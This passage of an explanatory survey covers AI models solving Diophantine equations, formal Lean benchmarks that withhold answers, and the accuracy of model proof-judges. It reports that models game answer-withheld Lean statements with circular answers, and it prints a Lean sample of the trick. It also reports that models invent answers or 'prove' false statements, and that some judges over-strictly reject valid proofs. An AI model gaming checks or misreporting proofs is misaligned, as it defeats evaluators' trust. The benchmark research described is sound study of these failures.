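Larger equations needed deeper methods. Booker's equation has size 29, and Denis Shatrov settled one of size 31 in February 2024. After that the project stalled on 30 two-variable equations of sizes 32 to 34, such as y³ − y = x⁴ + 2x − 2. Grechuk had known all of them since 2021, and nobody had settled any. Carl Siegel proved in 1929 that equations of this kind have only finitely many integer solutions, but his proof gives no limit on how large the solutions can be. With such a limit, checking all the integers within it would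 have settled each equation.

### What Grechuk and Go settled

In October 2026 Grechuk and Go proved that none of the 30 equations has an integer solution. For 25 of them they used the method illustrated above, though usually with more complicated expressions than x − y. For y³ − y = x⁴ + 2x − 2, the corresponding expression is y² − (2x + 2)y + 4x² + 3, and the number it must divide is the sum of the squares of two polynomials, one of degree four.

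The other five needed cubic reciprocity, which restricts divisors using cubes, as the classical fact above does using squares. These proofs combine many such restrictions. The one for y³ + xy − y = x⁴ − 4 uses 98 auxiliary polynomials linked in three networks, the largest with 766 links, and two smaller networks based on squares. Grechuk and Go say that a person could not feasibly check proofs like this in full, so they rely on Lean.

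They then covered all two-variable equations of size 35 and tried a second ordering, by "length", which is the sum of the degrees of an equation's terms plus the base-2 logarithms of its coefficients. For 2y³ + xy + x⁴ + 1 = 0, the degrees are 3, 2 and 4, and the coefficient 2 adds 1, for a length of 10.

| Two-variable equations | Total | With a solution | Without a solution | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
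| Size up to 35 | 243,145 | 179,860 | 63,285 | 0 |
| Length up to 12 | 751,836 | 527,512 | 224,322 | 2 |

The two groups overlap, and existing methods were enough for all but 211 of the equations, which were a minority. Grechuk and Go proved that 209 of these 211 have no integer solution and formalized all 209 proofs in Lean. For 174 of the equations, they needed only quadratic reciprocity, the theory behind the restrictions on divisors of U² + dV². The other two of the 211 are 4y³ + xy = 2x⁴ − 1 and 4y³ + y = x⁵ + x + 1.

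### What the models did and what people did

Grechuk and Go report that they gave the 30 equations to every model available to them, including ChatGPT 6 Astra Pro. At first none of the models solved any, but after repeated attempts Astra Pro solved one. Its proof was long and hard to read, with much of it spent on trivial points. The identity that made the proof work was hard to find and appeared with no explanation of where it came from.

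Grechuk and Go then cleaned up the proof, recognized that the identity was the important part, and worked out a general method for finding similar identities. They uploaded a description of the method to Astra Pro, which used it to solve the remaining equations, some instantly and others after several rounds and further hints.

The model found the key identities and the long cubic-reciprocity certificates, and produced proofs that Grechuk and Go rewrote. It also wrote the Lean proofs, though it needed a lot of guidance for some. Grechuk and Go checked that the Lean statements had the intended meaning. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, independently checked the identities and certificates and wrote self-contained versions of the individual proofs.

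This evidence doesn't clearly show how good Astra Pro is at settling equations by itself. It found an identity that nobody had found in five years, which took more than applying a known method. But it did not recognize, or at least did not explain, that the same idea would solve most of the other equations, and it made rapid progress only after people pointed this out. There is also no count of failed attempts. On a benchmark that allowed one try at each equation, the model would have scored about zero before the method was written up and much higher afterwards, even though the model itself had not changed.

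Models had also helped find solutions to some equations. A newcomer to MathOverflow used GPT-5.4 to solve a couple that Grechuk had posted in 2023 and that nobody had solved since. When an unknown contributor relies on a chatbot, a solution is much easier to accept than a proof.

### When one witness is not enough

A related problem is to decide whether an equation has infinitely many solutions. The smallest equation for which this was open at the start of 2026 is z² + y²z + x³ − 2 = 0, which has size 22. One solution is x = 1, y = 0, z = 1, but no finite list of solutions can prove that there are infinitely many.

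Epoch AI's *Solve the finiteness problem for all equations of size H ≤ 24* lists nine such equations. The first is quadratic in z, so the problem is to show that y⁴ − 4(x³ − 2) is a perfect square for infinitely many pairs of integers x and y. The mathematicians who contributed the problem are more than 99.9% confident that all nine equations have infinitely many solutions, and about 99% confident that proving it will take a powerful new method.

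Epoch AI's *Finiteness Problem for Diophantine Equations* requires three solutions of each equation with different values of x, all more than 50 digits long, rather than a proof that there are infinitely many. A program can check these solutions but could not easily check a prose proof. The assumption seems to be that a model could find numbers that large only if it had a way to generate infinitely many solutions. This is plausible but not certain, given the 44-digit solution that Grechuk and Ratcliffe report for a different equation.

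In June 2026 Epoch AI still listed the problem as unsolved. GPT-5.2 Pro had failed at it and at a warm-up version, which used an equation whose answer mathematicians already knew. It is unclear whether the problem has been solved since. The change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* open-problem collection, which runs to September, doesn't name it as solved. But according to the September entry, Epoch AI relabelled several problems as solved by humans and AI together, and the entry doesn't list them all. Epoch AI also stopped displaying failed attempts in June, so we can't infer anything about newer models from the absence of newer failures.

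### Neural networks that solve integrals

Neural networks were solving other kinds of equation before modern chatbots existed. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to find integrals and solve differential equations. They treated the task as translating one sequence of symbols, the problem, into another, the solution.

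Training such a network takes millions of solved problems. One way to make them is to work backwards. A program generates a random function, differentiates it, and uses the derivative as the problem and the original function as the answer. For example, x² sin x gives the problem of integrating 2x sin x + x² cos x. On 500 test integrals made this way, the network solved over 99%, while the commercial program Mathematica solved 84% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. On first-order differential equations, the figures were 97% and 77%. The network could propose up to 50 answers to each problem and got credit if any was right.

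Giving credit in this way is reasonable, because a proposed integral is a kind of witness that one can check by seeing whether differentiating it gives back the original function. But working backwards from answers to problems also guarantees that every problem has an answer. The function e^(−x²) has no integral that can be written in elementary functions, and Lample and Charton's network was never trained to recognize such cases. In a review published the same year, Ernest Davis objected that the test set had built-in biases and that the comparison with Mathematica therefore needed heavy qualification.

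Later work has applied the same approach to harder problems. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained transformers to find Lyapunov functions, which resemble a measure of energy and prove that a physical system is stable, meaning that it will settle down instead of flying apart. There is no general method for finding them. The transformers did better than existing algorithms on polynomial systems and found new Lyapunov functions for some non-polynomial ones. Here again, a correct answer proves that the system is stable, but the system may still be stable when the transformer finds nothing.

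### Tests that include unsolvable problems

A test containing only solvable problems, like Zhang and Graf's Diophantine items, can't show whether a model recognizes unsolvable ones. Several benchmarks from 2025 include problems without a proper answer, but most of these are unsolvable in a different sense from x²y + 2y + 1 = 0. For example, if a word problem gives the price of a pen but not the number of pens, the total is undetermined, and a careful reader will notice the missing number without proving a theorem.

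*ReliableMath* (Xue et al., 2025) combines ordinary problems with versions made unsolvable by removing or contradicting a condition. Given a standard prompt, models tended to make up answers to the unsolvable problems. When the prompt told them that they could declare a problem unsolvable, larger models did this much more often and remained about as accurate on the solvable problems. Small models hardly improved. Testing both groups matters because a model that called every problem unsolvable would get full marks on the unsolvable ones.

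Training can make models more likely to invent answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct final answers, is one of the main ways to improve mathematical performance. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard training of this kind could cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions by more than 80%, probably because a model gets no reward for declining when every training problem has an answer. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the models' tendency to decline such questions.

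*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) comes closer to the Diophantine case. Its problems are theorems from recent competitions, altered to be false, so a model has to do some mathematics to find the error. GPT-5, the best model tested, accepted the false statement and tried to prove it 29% of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these rates are better treated as evidence that the problem exists than as estimates for late 2026.

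An unjustified "no" to a Diophantine equation is much harder to catch than an invented solution, and it may be correct. All 209 resistant equations that Grechuk and Go settled have no solution, so a model that answered "no" to each without any reasoning would have been right.

A simple search can also give correct answers without proving them. Grechuk and Go found that whenever a two-variable equation of size up to 35 has an integer solution, it has one in which x or y is no larger than 767 in absolute value. The extreme case is 2x³ + xy + 2y² + 7 = 0, whose only solution is x = −767, y = −21,051. A program could therefore try every value of each variable from −767 to 767, solve for the other, and answer "yes" if it found a solution and "no" otherwise. It would be right about all 243,145 equations in the table's first row. Their classification now guarantees this, but the program would have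 been just as accurate in 2021, when nobody could prove the answer for 71 of the equations.

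## How can a test require both the right answer and a proof of it?

A test that grades only a "yes" or "no" answer can give credit for a correct answer without a proof. Benchmarks for theorem provers require a complete proof, but the statement to be proved often already contains the answer, so the model doesn't have to find it.

### When the statement contains the answer

Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, use this small problem as an example: find all real numbers x such that

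(x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³

This can't go into Lean as it stands, because "find all x" is a request, and a theorem has to be something true or false. Usually the person or model writing the formal statement works out the answer first and puts it in:

```
theorem answer_given :
    {x : ℝ | (x - 3)^3 + (x - 7)^3 = (2*x - 10)^3} = {3, 5, 7} := by
  sorry
```

The left side is the set of all real x that satisfy the equation, and the theorem is that this set consists of 3, 5 and 7.

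Including the answer in the statement makes the problem much easier. The equation rearranges to a cubic, which has at most three roots, so a solver who sees the statement can substitute 3, 5 and 7, confirm that all three work, and stop. Without the answer, the solver needs an idea, such as noticing that the two brackets on the left add up to the bracket on the right. Since a³ + b³ = (a + b)³ simplifies to 3ab(a + b) = 0, one of x − 3, x − 7 and 2x − 10 must be zero.

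Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *PutnamBench* from problems in the Putnam, an American university competition. They estimate that roughly 60% of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof, and warn that finding the answer can be the hardest part.

A statement can also give away part of the answer in its assumptions. One miniF2F problem asks for the positive solution of 2x² = 4x + 9, written in simplified form as (a + √b)/c, and then for a + b + c. The solution is (2 + √22)/2, so the total is 26. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discover and Prove* that the original formal version assumed c = 2. They replaced this assumption with the requirements that a and c have no common factor and that no square greater than 1 divides b. Without such conditions, the solution could also be written as (4 + √88)/4, which gives a total of 96.

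Language models that translate problems into Lean do the same thing. *Lean-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a textbook exercise that asks for the order of each element of the integers modulo 12, meaning how many copies of the element must be added to reach zero. GPT-5 worked out the orders and wrote them into the theorem, so a prover only had to confirm them.

### A gap for the answer, and how to cheat

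The alternative is to leave two gaps, one for the answer and one for the proof:

```
abbrev solutions : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem answer_withheld :
    {x : ℝ | (x - 3)^3 + (x - 7)^3 = (2*x - 10)^3} = solutions := by
  sorry
```

The solver must replace the first `sorry` with a set of real numbers and the second with a proof that it is the right set. PutnamBench supports both this version, which Liu, Yin and colleagues call "Hard Mode", and an "Easy Mode" that gives the answer and requires only the proof.

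Unfortunately, this version has a very short solution:

```
abbrev solutions : Set ℝ :=
  {x | (x - 3)^3 + (x - 7)^3 = (2*x - 10)^3}

theorem answer_withheld :
    {x : ℝ | (x - 3)^3 + (x - 7)^3 = (2*x - 10)^3} = solutions := by
  rfl
```

The answer is now "the solutions are the numbers that solve the equation", and the tactic `rfl` proves it because both sides are the same by definition. Lean correctly accepts the proof, since the theorem is true. But the theorem doesn't include the unwritten requirement that an answer should tell the reader something new, which a person marking a prose solution would apply without thinking.

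Models often exploit this. In *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025) later tested GPT-5.4 on 346 Putnam problems with the answers withheld, allowing four attempts at each. Lean accepted solutions to 142 of the problems, but only 8 of those solutions had an acceptable answer. The prover Goedel-Prover-V2, allowed 32 attempts at each problem, produced 7 acceptable solutions and 99 spurious ones.

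Sun and colleagues filter out such answers by listing, for each problem, the symbols that an answer may contain. In one of their examples, from a 2026 AIME exam, the answer is 245, the smallest possible length of a triangle's side. Lean would also accept an expression meaning "the smallest number with the required property", but the list for AIME problems allows only plain numerals. University problems need a wider range of symbols, which makes the filter less safe. The circular answer above uses only a set, an equation and basic arithmetic, all of which a legitimate answer to another problem might need. Sun and colleagues also inspected the solutions that passed the filter by hand and found no circular ones.

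A carelessly written theorem can leave a different loophole. If it requires only that every x satisfying the equation belong to `solutions`, the solver can answer "all real numbers". Liu, Yin and colleagues found a one-way statement of this kind for an inequality from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad. The statement required a proof that every solution lies in a certain interval, but not that every number in the interval is a solution. Such a theorem is weaker than the original problem when the answer is given, and trivial when the solver must supply it.

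Proofs written in prose avoid these loopholes, but a person or another model has to grade them, whereas a formal test would use the kernel. The instructions in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) tell a model to find the answer and write a rigorous proof of it. The grading rule gives 1 for a completely correct solution and 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details.

### Solving as a checked process

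In both Lean versions above, the solver can find the answer by any means, including guessing, before the checked part begins. In *Beyond Theorem Proving*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) proposed bringing the search for the answer inside the proof assistant too. Their framework, formal problem-solving, keeps track of holes, which are unknown values still to be filled in, and goals, which are statements still to be proved. Each step changes the holes or the goals, and Lean checks it. The problem is solved when no holes or goals remain.

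One of their examples concerns a two-digit number that equals the product of its digits plus their sum. What is its units digit? If the digits are a and b, then 10a + b = ab + a + b, which simplifies to 9a = ab, so b = 9. (The number could be 29, since 18 + 11 = 29.) A formal solution can go like this:

1. At the start there is one hole, w, for the answer, and the main goal is w = b.
2. The solver splits this goal into two, w ≤ b and b ≤ w.
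3. Since b is a digit, the solver already knows that b ≤ 9. Using this fact to prove b ≤ w fills the hole with 9.
4. The remaining goal is now 9 ≤ b, which follows from the equation.

Step 3 is a guess, because b ≤ 9 holds for any digit. If the true answer had been 7, the solver would have been stuck with a false goal at step 4. The framework therefore guarantees that the final answer satisfies the formal statement, but not that the solver derived it in a way a person would recognize. Circular answers are still possible, since filling the hole with b itself would prove w = b immediately.

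Liu, Zheng and colleagues also designed a stricter, "deductive" version for problems that ask for all solutions. The solver first reasons forward from the conditions to an explicit answer, then backward to show that the answer satisfies the conditions. In the cubic example, the forward part shows that x must be 3, 5 or 7, and the backward part confirms that each value works. The forward part alone shows that the list includes every solution, but the list could also include numbers that aren't solutions.

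To check a submitted answer, the framework uses Lean to try to prove it equal to a reference answer with only a handful of routine tactics. Some limit is necessary because a circular answer also equals the reference answer, and a strong enough prover could show it. The routine tactics can show that 1/2 equals 2/4, but they should not be able to solve the original problem. On 300 answers that people had already marked, this comparison accepted no wrong answers and about 97% of the right ones.

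Liu, Zheng and colleagues then rewrote problems from three existing benchmarks to remove the answer, and tested four theorem-proving models on them. The table gives the best score in each column. The scores are from 2025, and the models are now far behind current ones.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved, answer withheld | Proved, answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath500 | 387 | 23.8% | 47.6% |
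| MiniF2F-Solving | 375 | 27.5% | 53.6% |
| PutnamBench-Solving | 324 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Withholding the answer roughly halved the best scores on the two easier benchmarks. On the Putnam problems, the difference was between solving one problem and solving five, too few to tell much. One model, LeanSTaR, solved none of the Putnam problems but submitted proofs with unacceptable answers for 41% of them. The fourth model, TheoremLlama, did better on the two easier benchmarks when the answer was missing. Liu, Zheng and colleagues rechecked this result but found no explanation.

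The models had trained on complete statements, so the unfamiliar format may explain some of the gap. In the deductive version, DeepSeek-V3, a general model, solved up to 15.5% of FormalMath500 and 21.9% of MiniF2F-Solving, and it almost never submitted an unacceptable answer.

### Finding the answer in prose first

General language models are much better than specialized provers at finding answers, so it makes sense to use one for the answer and the other for the proof. In *Discover and Prove*, the open model GPT-OSS-120B solves the problem in ordinary prose, checks and corrects its solution up to 30 times, and puts its answer into the Lean statement. Goedel-Prover-V2, with 32 billion parameters, then gets 32 attempts at a proof. The next table compares this system with the same prover given statements that already contain the answer, also with 32 attempts.

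| Benchmark | Problems | Problems that ask for an answer | Right answers found | Proved, answer given | Proved, answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 660 | 340 | 293 | 43 | 36 |
| miniF2F | 244 | 197 | 197 | 215 | 201 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 45 | 32 | 10 | 9 |
| FIMO | 149 | 70 | 43 | 4 | 3 |

The gap is now much smaller, but the totals understate it because they include problems that ask only for a proof, which are the same in both versions. These made up 17 of the 36 Putnam problems the prover proved without being given answers. If it also proved 17 of them in the other run, then it proved about 26 of the problems that ask for an answer when given the answer and 19 when not.

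On miniF2F, the model found every answer but the system still proved 14 fewer theorems, so wrong answers can't explain the drop. The new statements may be harder to prove. Liu, Yin and colleagues corrected about 15 errors in miniF2F, including eight problems where the old statement required a bound but not a proof that any value reaches it. Some of the difference between the two scores therefore doesn't come from the difficulty of discovering answers.

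Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 201 of the miniF2F theorems when the work was divided, but only 57 when it was given the statements with both gaps and had to fill both itself.

Sun and colleagues obtained a similar result with a stronger general model. In their system, GPT-5.4 can write small programs to search for examples before it gives an answer, and Goedel-Prover-V2 then has 32 attempts to prove that answer. On the 346 Putnam problems, the system found 303 right answers but proved only 17, at a cost of about $475. Formal proof was by far the larger obstacle, since supplying the right answers to the other 43 problems would have added only two or three proofs at the same success rate.

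Answers to old Putnam problems are easy to find online, so the model may have remembered some of them. But the same system also found 68 of 75 answers to competition problems from 2026, which came out after its training data ended, and proved 18 of them.

### Several candidate answers at once

A model that samples several solutions to a problem often produces several different answers. Lean can help choose between them because, if the formal statement is right, only the right answer has a proof. But trying each candidate separately takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (October 2026), Lin, Zhang and colleagues trained two small provers to consider all the candidates in one attempt. Each attempt produces a proof and a list of the answers it should work for. The prover may also propose a new answer, but only if all the candidates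 are integers or decimals and the new answer is too. This restriction prevents it from proposing an answer that merely restates the question.

Lin and colleagues tested this on 630 school-level and competition problems, with up to eight attempts at each. A very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, supplied the candidate answers. The smaller of the two provers, with 1.7 billion parameters, proved the right answer to 40.5% of the problems, compared with 34.6% for the original prover trying candidates one at a time. Across all the models tested, the new method matched the old one's final accuracy with 16,400 tokens of output per problem instead of 104,700.

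In another experiment, Lin and colleagues controlled whether the right answer was among eight candidates and gave the 1.7-billion-parameter prover five attempts. Lean accepted some answer for 35.7% of the statements when the right one was on the list and for 22.3% when it wasn't. When the right answer was missing and the prover could not propose new ones, Lean still accepted an answer for 6.6%. Every available answer was wrong in that case, so those 6.6% must come from formal statements that don't match the original problems.

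One way to catch a wrong formal statement is to check whether Lean accepts two answers to a problem that has only one. For example, one problem was to find how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The formal version required only a number that divides 12, so both 3 and 6 satisfied it and could be proved.

### Does the gap persist for the strongest systems?

Nobody seems to have published scores for the strongest provers both with the answers given and with them withheld. When Sun and colleagues looked at the PutnamBench leaderboard for Lean in 2026, it had 33 entries with the answers given and only 2 with them withheld. In August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) solved all 672 of the benchmark's Lean problems, for an average of about $74 each, but the company didn't specify in its account of the run which version of the statements it used. Liu, Yin and colleagues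 tested a stronger pair, GPT-5 and the prover Aristotle, with the answers withheld. The pair solved 13 of 20 problems, but the test included only five problems from each benchmark and had no matching run with the answers given.

The gap is probably small for a system that can prove nearly every true statement in a benchmark, because it can try candidate answers one by one until a proof succeeds. Google DeepMind (2024) described AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, as generating candidate solutions and then proving or disproving them in Lean. Withholding the answer from such a system would mainly increase the computation it needs, since it may use a lot on each wrong candidate before giving up.

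## Can language models tell a valid proof from a flawed one?

In 2026 the best models were good at telling valid proofs from flawed ones when the proofs were short and formal. But in a test built from hard cases, they still accepted at least a quarter of the flawed university-level proofs written in prose.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose that a judge reads 20 valid proofs and 80 flawed ones, with these results. The numbers are invented.

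| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Flawed proofs | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The judge rejects 2 of the 20 valid proofs, a false rejection rate of 10%, and accepts 40 of the 80 flawed ones, a false acceptance rate of 50%. It classifies 58 of the 100 proofs correctly, whereas rejecting every proof would have scored 80%. The judge is still of some use, because 18 of the 58 proofs it accepts are valid, or 31%, compared with 20% of all the proofs.

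If the same judge checks 80 valid proofs and 20 flawed ones, it accepts 72 of the valid proofs and rejects 10 of the flawed ones. Its accuracy rises to 82% although its ability hasn't changed, and 88% of the proofs it accepts are now valid.

Researchers often average the accuracy on valid proofs and the accuracy on flawed ones, so that the mix of the two doesn't affect the score. That gives (90 + 50)/2 = 70% for this judge in both cases. Some instead use the harmonic mean, which penalizes unequal accuracies more and gives 2·90·50/(90 + 50), or about 64%. A judge that accepts every proof scores 50% on the ordinary average and zero on the harmonic mean, while flipping a coin scores about 50% on both. Some papers use "false positive" for a flawed proof that was accepted and others for a valid one that was rejected, so "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are safer terms.

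### ProofGrid

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2025), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs*, introduced ProofGrid, a benchmark in pure logic. Its problems have no mathematical subject matter, so remembering theorems doesn't help. In the propositional part, letters stand for statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". The proofs use a small language called NDL, which the prompt explains in full, and a program determines the right verdict on each proof. A very short checking item could look like this:

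```
assert premise-1 := (A & C)
assert premise-2 := (C ==> B)
# Goal: B
{
  C BY left-and on (A & C);
  B BY mp on premise-2, C
}
```

The premises are "A and C" and "if C then B". The rule `left-and` extracts the left half of an "and" statement, which is A, so the first step is wrong. The goal follows from the premises, and changing `left-and` to `right-and` would repair the proof. The model should still reject the proof as written, give the number of the faulty line, classify the error as logical rather than syntactic, and describe it. This item is made up, but the faulty step comes from a proof by DeepSeek-R1. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), the extended report on the benchmark, quotes it.

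The propositional checking test has 300 proofs, about half of them flawed. Some of the flawed proofs contain errors that Arkoudas and Batzoglou inserted at random, and others contain errors that models made. In other tasks, models write proofs, restore formulas and rule names hidden in a proof (inpainting), or supply whole missing passages (gap-filling). A harder writing task uses problems from families known to be difficult, such as graph colouring. Models may take larger steps in this task, but each step can cite at most five earlier statements, so that a model can't just cite all the premises and declare the goal proved.

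In the equational part, a proof is a chain of expressions, each transformed into the next using the given equations. To get credit for checking a proof, a model must justify every step if the proof is correct, or locate and explain the first error if it is flawed. The table shows the percentage of items each model got right, for five of the 15 models.

| Task | GPT-5 | Grok-4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
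|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional: checking | 86 | 78 | 85 | 84 | 72 |
| Propositional: writing | 62 | 63 | 55 | 59 | 39 |
| Propositional: inpainting | 62 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 51 |
| Propositional: gap-filling | 85 | 58 | 59 | 56 | 23 |
| Propositional: harder writing | 40 | 51 | 23 | 36 | 14 |
| Equational: checking | 67 | 54 | 52 | 52 | 24 |
| Equational: restoring the equations used | 77 | 60 | 67 | 77 | 39 |
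| Equational: gap-filling | 56 | 55 | 33 | 43 | 17 |

GPT-4o scored 54% on checking propositional proofs and 4% on checking equational ones, but the equational test was also marked more strictly, so equational proofs may not be harder to check. In the propositional test, a model got full credit for rejecting a flawed proof even if the error it reported didn't exist. GPT-4o's score on that test is hardly better than guessing, which doesn't help on the equational test.

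The extended report covers 24 models and gives credit for a rejection only if the model correctly identifies the first error. This requirement cut GPT-4o's score from 51% to 23% and o3's from 92% to 82%, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell only from 97% to 94%. Some of the weaker models gave the same verdict on most proofs. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300, while Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84%.

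Four strong models also judged 50 much longer proofs, of 720 to 987 lines, nine of which contained a single inserted error. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 69% of its verdicts correct, and GPT-5.4 got 48%. Accepting every proof would have scored 82%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou infer that the models weren't reliably recognizing the structure of the proofs. The accuracy figures alone don't establish this, since a judge that caught all nine errors but wrongly rejected 15 valid proofs would still score 70%, though it wouldn't be much use.

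The models were also inconsistent. In several proofs, GPT-5 correctly flagged a step that skipped a double negation, but it accepted the same kind of step in another. Grok-4 rejected one valid proof, but its page-long description of the supposed error concluded that the proof was correct.

### Judging proofs in prose

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent competition problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake.

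GPT-5 had an average accuracy of 90% over valid and flawed solutions when it judged each solution as a whole. This fell to 71% when it had to name the first flawed step, but was 77% when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it marked wrong. The weakest judges accepted almost everything. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracies on valid and flawed steps had an average of 54% but a harmonic mean of only 18%. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, still accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that an equality held at one point and then treated it as true everywhere.

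*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 888 proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts had separated fatal errors, which made a proof invalid, from slips that a small correction would fix. The table gives percentages. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also matched the experts' analysis. Another model, which agreed with experts 96.7% of the time, judged whether it matched.

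| Model | Valid proofs wrongly rejected | Flawed proofs wrongly accepted | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 21 | 27 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22 | 29 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 62 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 | 61 | 32 |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the flawed proofs, but its explanation was wrong or incomplete for about a quarter of those it rejected. The models would probably err less often on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were easy to judge and kept those on which an automatic judge wavered. These results also predate the GPT-6 models.

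Almost all of GPT-5.5's false rejections came from excessive strictness, such as treating a harmless choice of notation, or the omission of a detail that proofs conventionally leave out, as a real error. *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses lemmas from research papers, describes the same tendency in its model judges. Some of these rejections may reflect a different standard for how much detail a proof needs, and mathematicians don't always agree on that either.

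Neither benchmark has a separate human score, because the experts' labels serve as the answer key. But graders do not always agree. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several people independently graded answers to 18 research-level questions, and their agreement varied considerably between grading categories. A model could therefore lose points for a reasonable judgement that differs from the key.

Automatic judges do better when they have a reference solution and a marking scheme. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, which uses both to mark olympiad-style proofs. Across 14 models, its average grades correlated with human grades at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. But averages can hide errors on individual proofs. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), ProofAutoGrader marked 98 almost-correct solutions as fully correct and 27 as incorrect.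 ProofAutoGrader's developers recommend using it alongside human graders.

In a manual audit for *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, reviewers agreed with 45 of 50 automatic grades, called four debatable and rejected one. The reviewers were also assessing the automatic judge's explanations, which may have influenced them.

### Asking for proofs of false statements

One can also test a model's judgement by asking it to prove something false. Any proof it offers must be wrong, so nobody has to check the argument. BrokenMath did this with altered competition theorems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, which uses claims that new research papers have refuted, such as disproved conjectures. In one example, the model has to try to prove that there is a finite noncommutative group of odd order in which exactly 1 in 17 pairs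 of elements commute.

The model gets three points for identifying the statement as false and none for claiming to prove it. It gets two points for admitting that it can't find a proof, or for openly proving a modified statement. If it changes the statement without saying so, it gets at most one point. A model that always admitted it couldn't find a proof would score 66.7%.

| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
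|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |

When Dekoninck and colleagues introduced the benchmark in March, models regularly claimed to have proved false statements. On the August problems, GPT-6 Astra never did so in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91, which earned it 82% of the available points. Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored higher by always saying they couldn't prove the statement.

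A cautious model has an advantage here because none of the statements is true. But GPT-6.1 Sol also answered more than 90% of the questions in a companion test drawn from new papers, so its caution on BrokenArXiv isn't due to a general inability to do research-level mathematics. These results show that some models have become much more likely to report that their own proofs failed, but the tests don't measure how well these models would find an error in someone else's proof of a true statement.

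### Is checking easier than proving?

If proofs are easier to check than to find, a model should be able to judge proofs that it could not have written.

All 15 models in the first ProofGrid study scored higher on checking simple propositional proofs than on writing them, but guessing raises only the checking scores. In the extended report, where models also had to locate errors, o3 scored 82% on checking and 53% on writing, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92% and 93%. Forgiving minor slips in the written proofs raised the writing scores to 80% for o3 and 99% for Claude Opus 4.5.

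Pandit and colleagues had three models judge their own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps a model labelled correctly was larger than the share it had written correctly. If a model had accepted every step, the two shares would have been equal, so on those problems the models rejected more bad steps than good ones. This shows that they could improve on their own work by checking it, but not that they could judge proofs far beyond their ability.

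Kong and colleagues compared proving and judging on the same 31 qualifying-exam problems. Across 11 models, the rank correlation between proving theorems and rejecting flawed proofs for the right reason was 0.78. The lowest-ranked model, gpt-oss-120b, proved 6% of the theorems and rejected 32% of the flawed proofs for the right reason. The highest-ranked, GPT-5.5, proved 62% and rejected 64%. However, GPT-5.5 accepted only 53% of the valid proofs, and models that were better at proving tended to accept fewer of them. The proving scores also contain errors, because an automatic judge produced them.

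Models that are better at writing proofs in prose tend to be better at spotting flaws in them. But that skill doesn't ensure that a model requires the right amount of detail when checking a proof. GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs but missed many in other models' proofs.

### When a model can judge its own work

If a model can judge proofs, it can write several, check each one and keep one that passes. But each extra attempt is another chance for the model to accept a flawed proof, whereas a proof assistant's kernel will not accept a proof of a false theorem, however many attempts are made, unless the kernel has a bug. If a model judge accepts 15% of flawed proofs and the prover cannot prove the theorem, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%. Real attempts often repeat the same mistakes, so the chance would usually be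 lower, but it still rises with the number of attempts.

On easier problems the same judge is much more useful. If 80% of the proofs are valid and the judge accepts 80% of the valid ones, more than 95% of the proofs it accepts will be valid. Judging its own work therefore helps a model most on problems it can usually solve.

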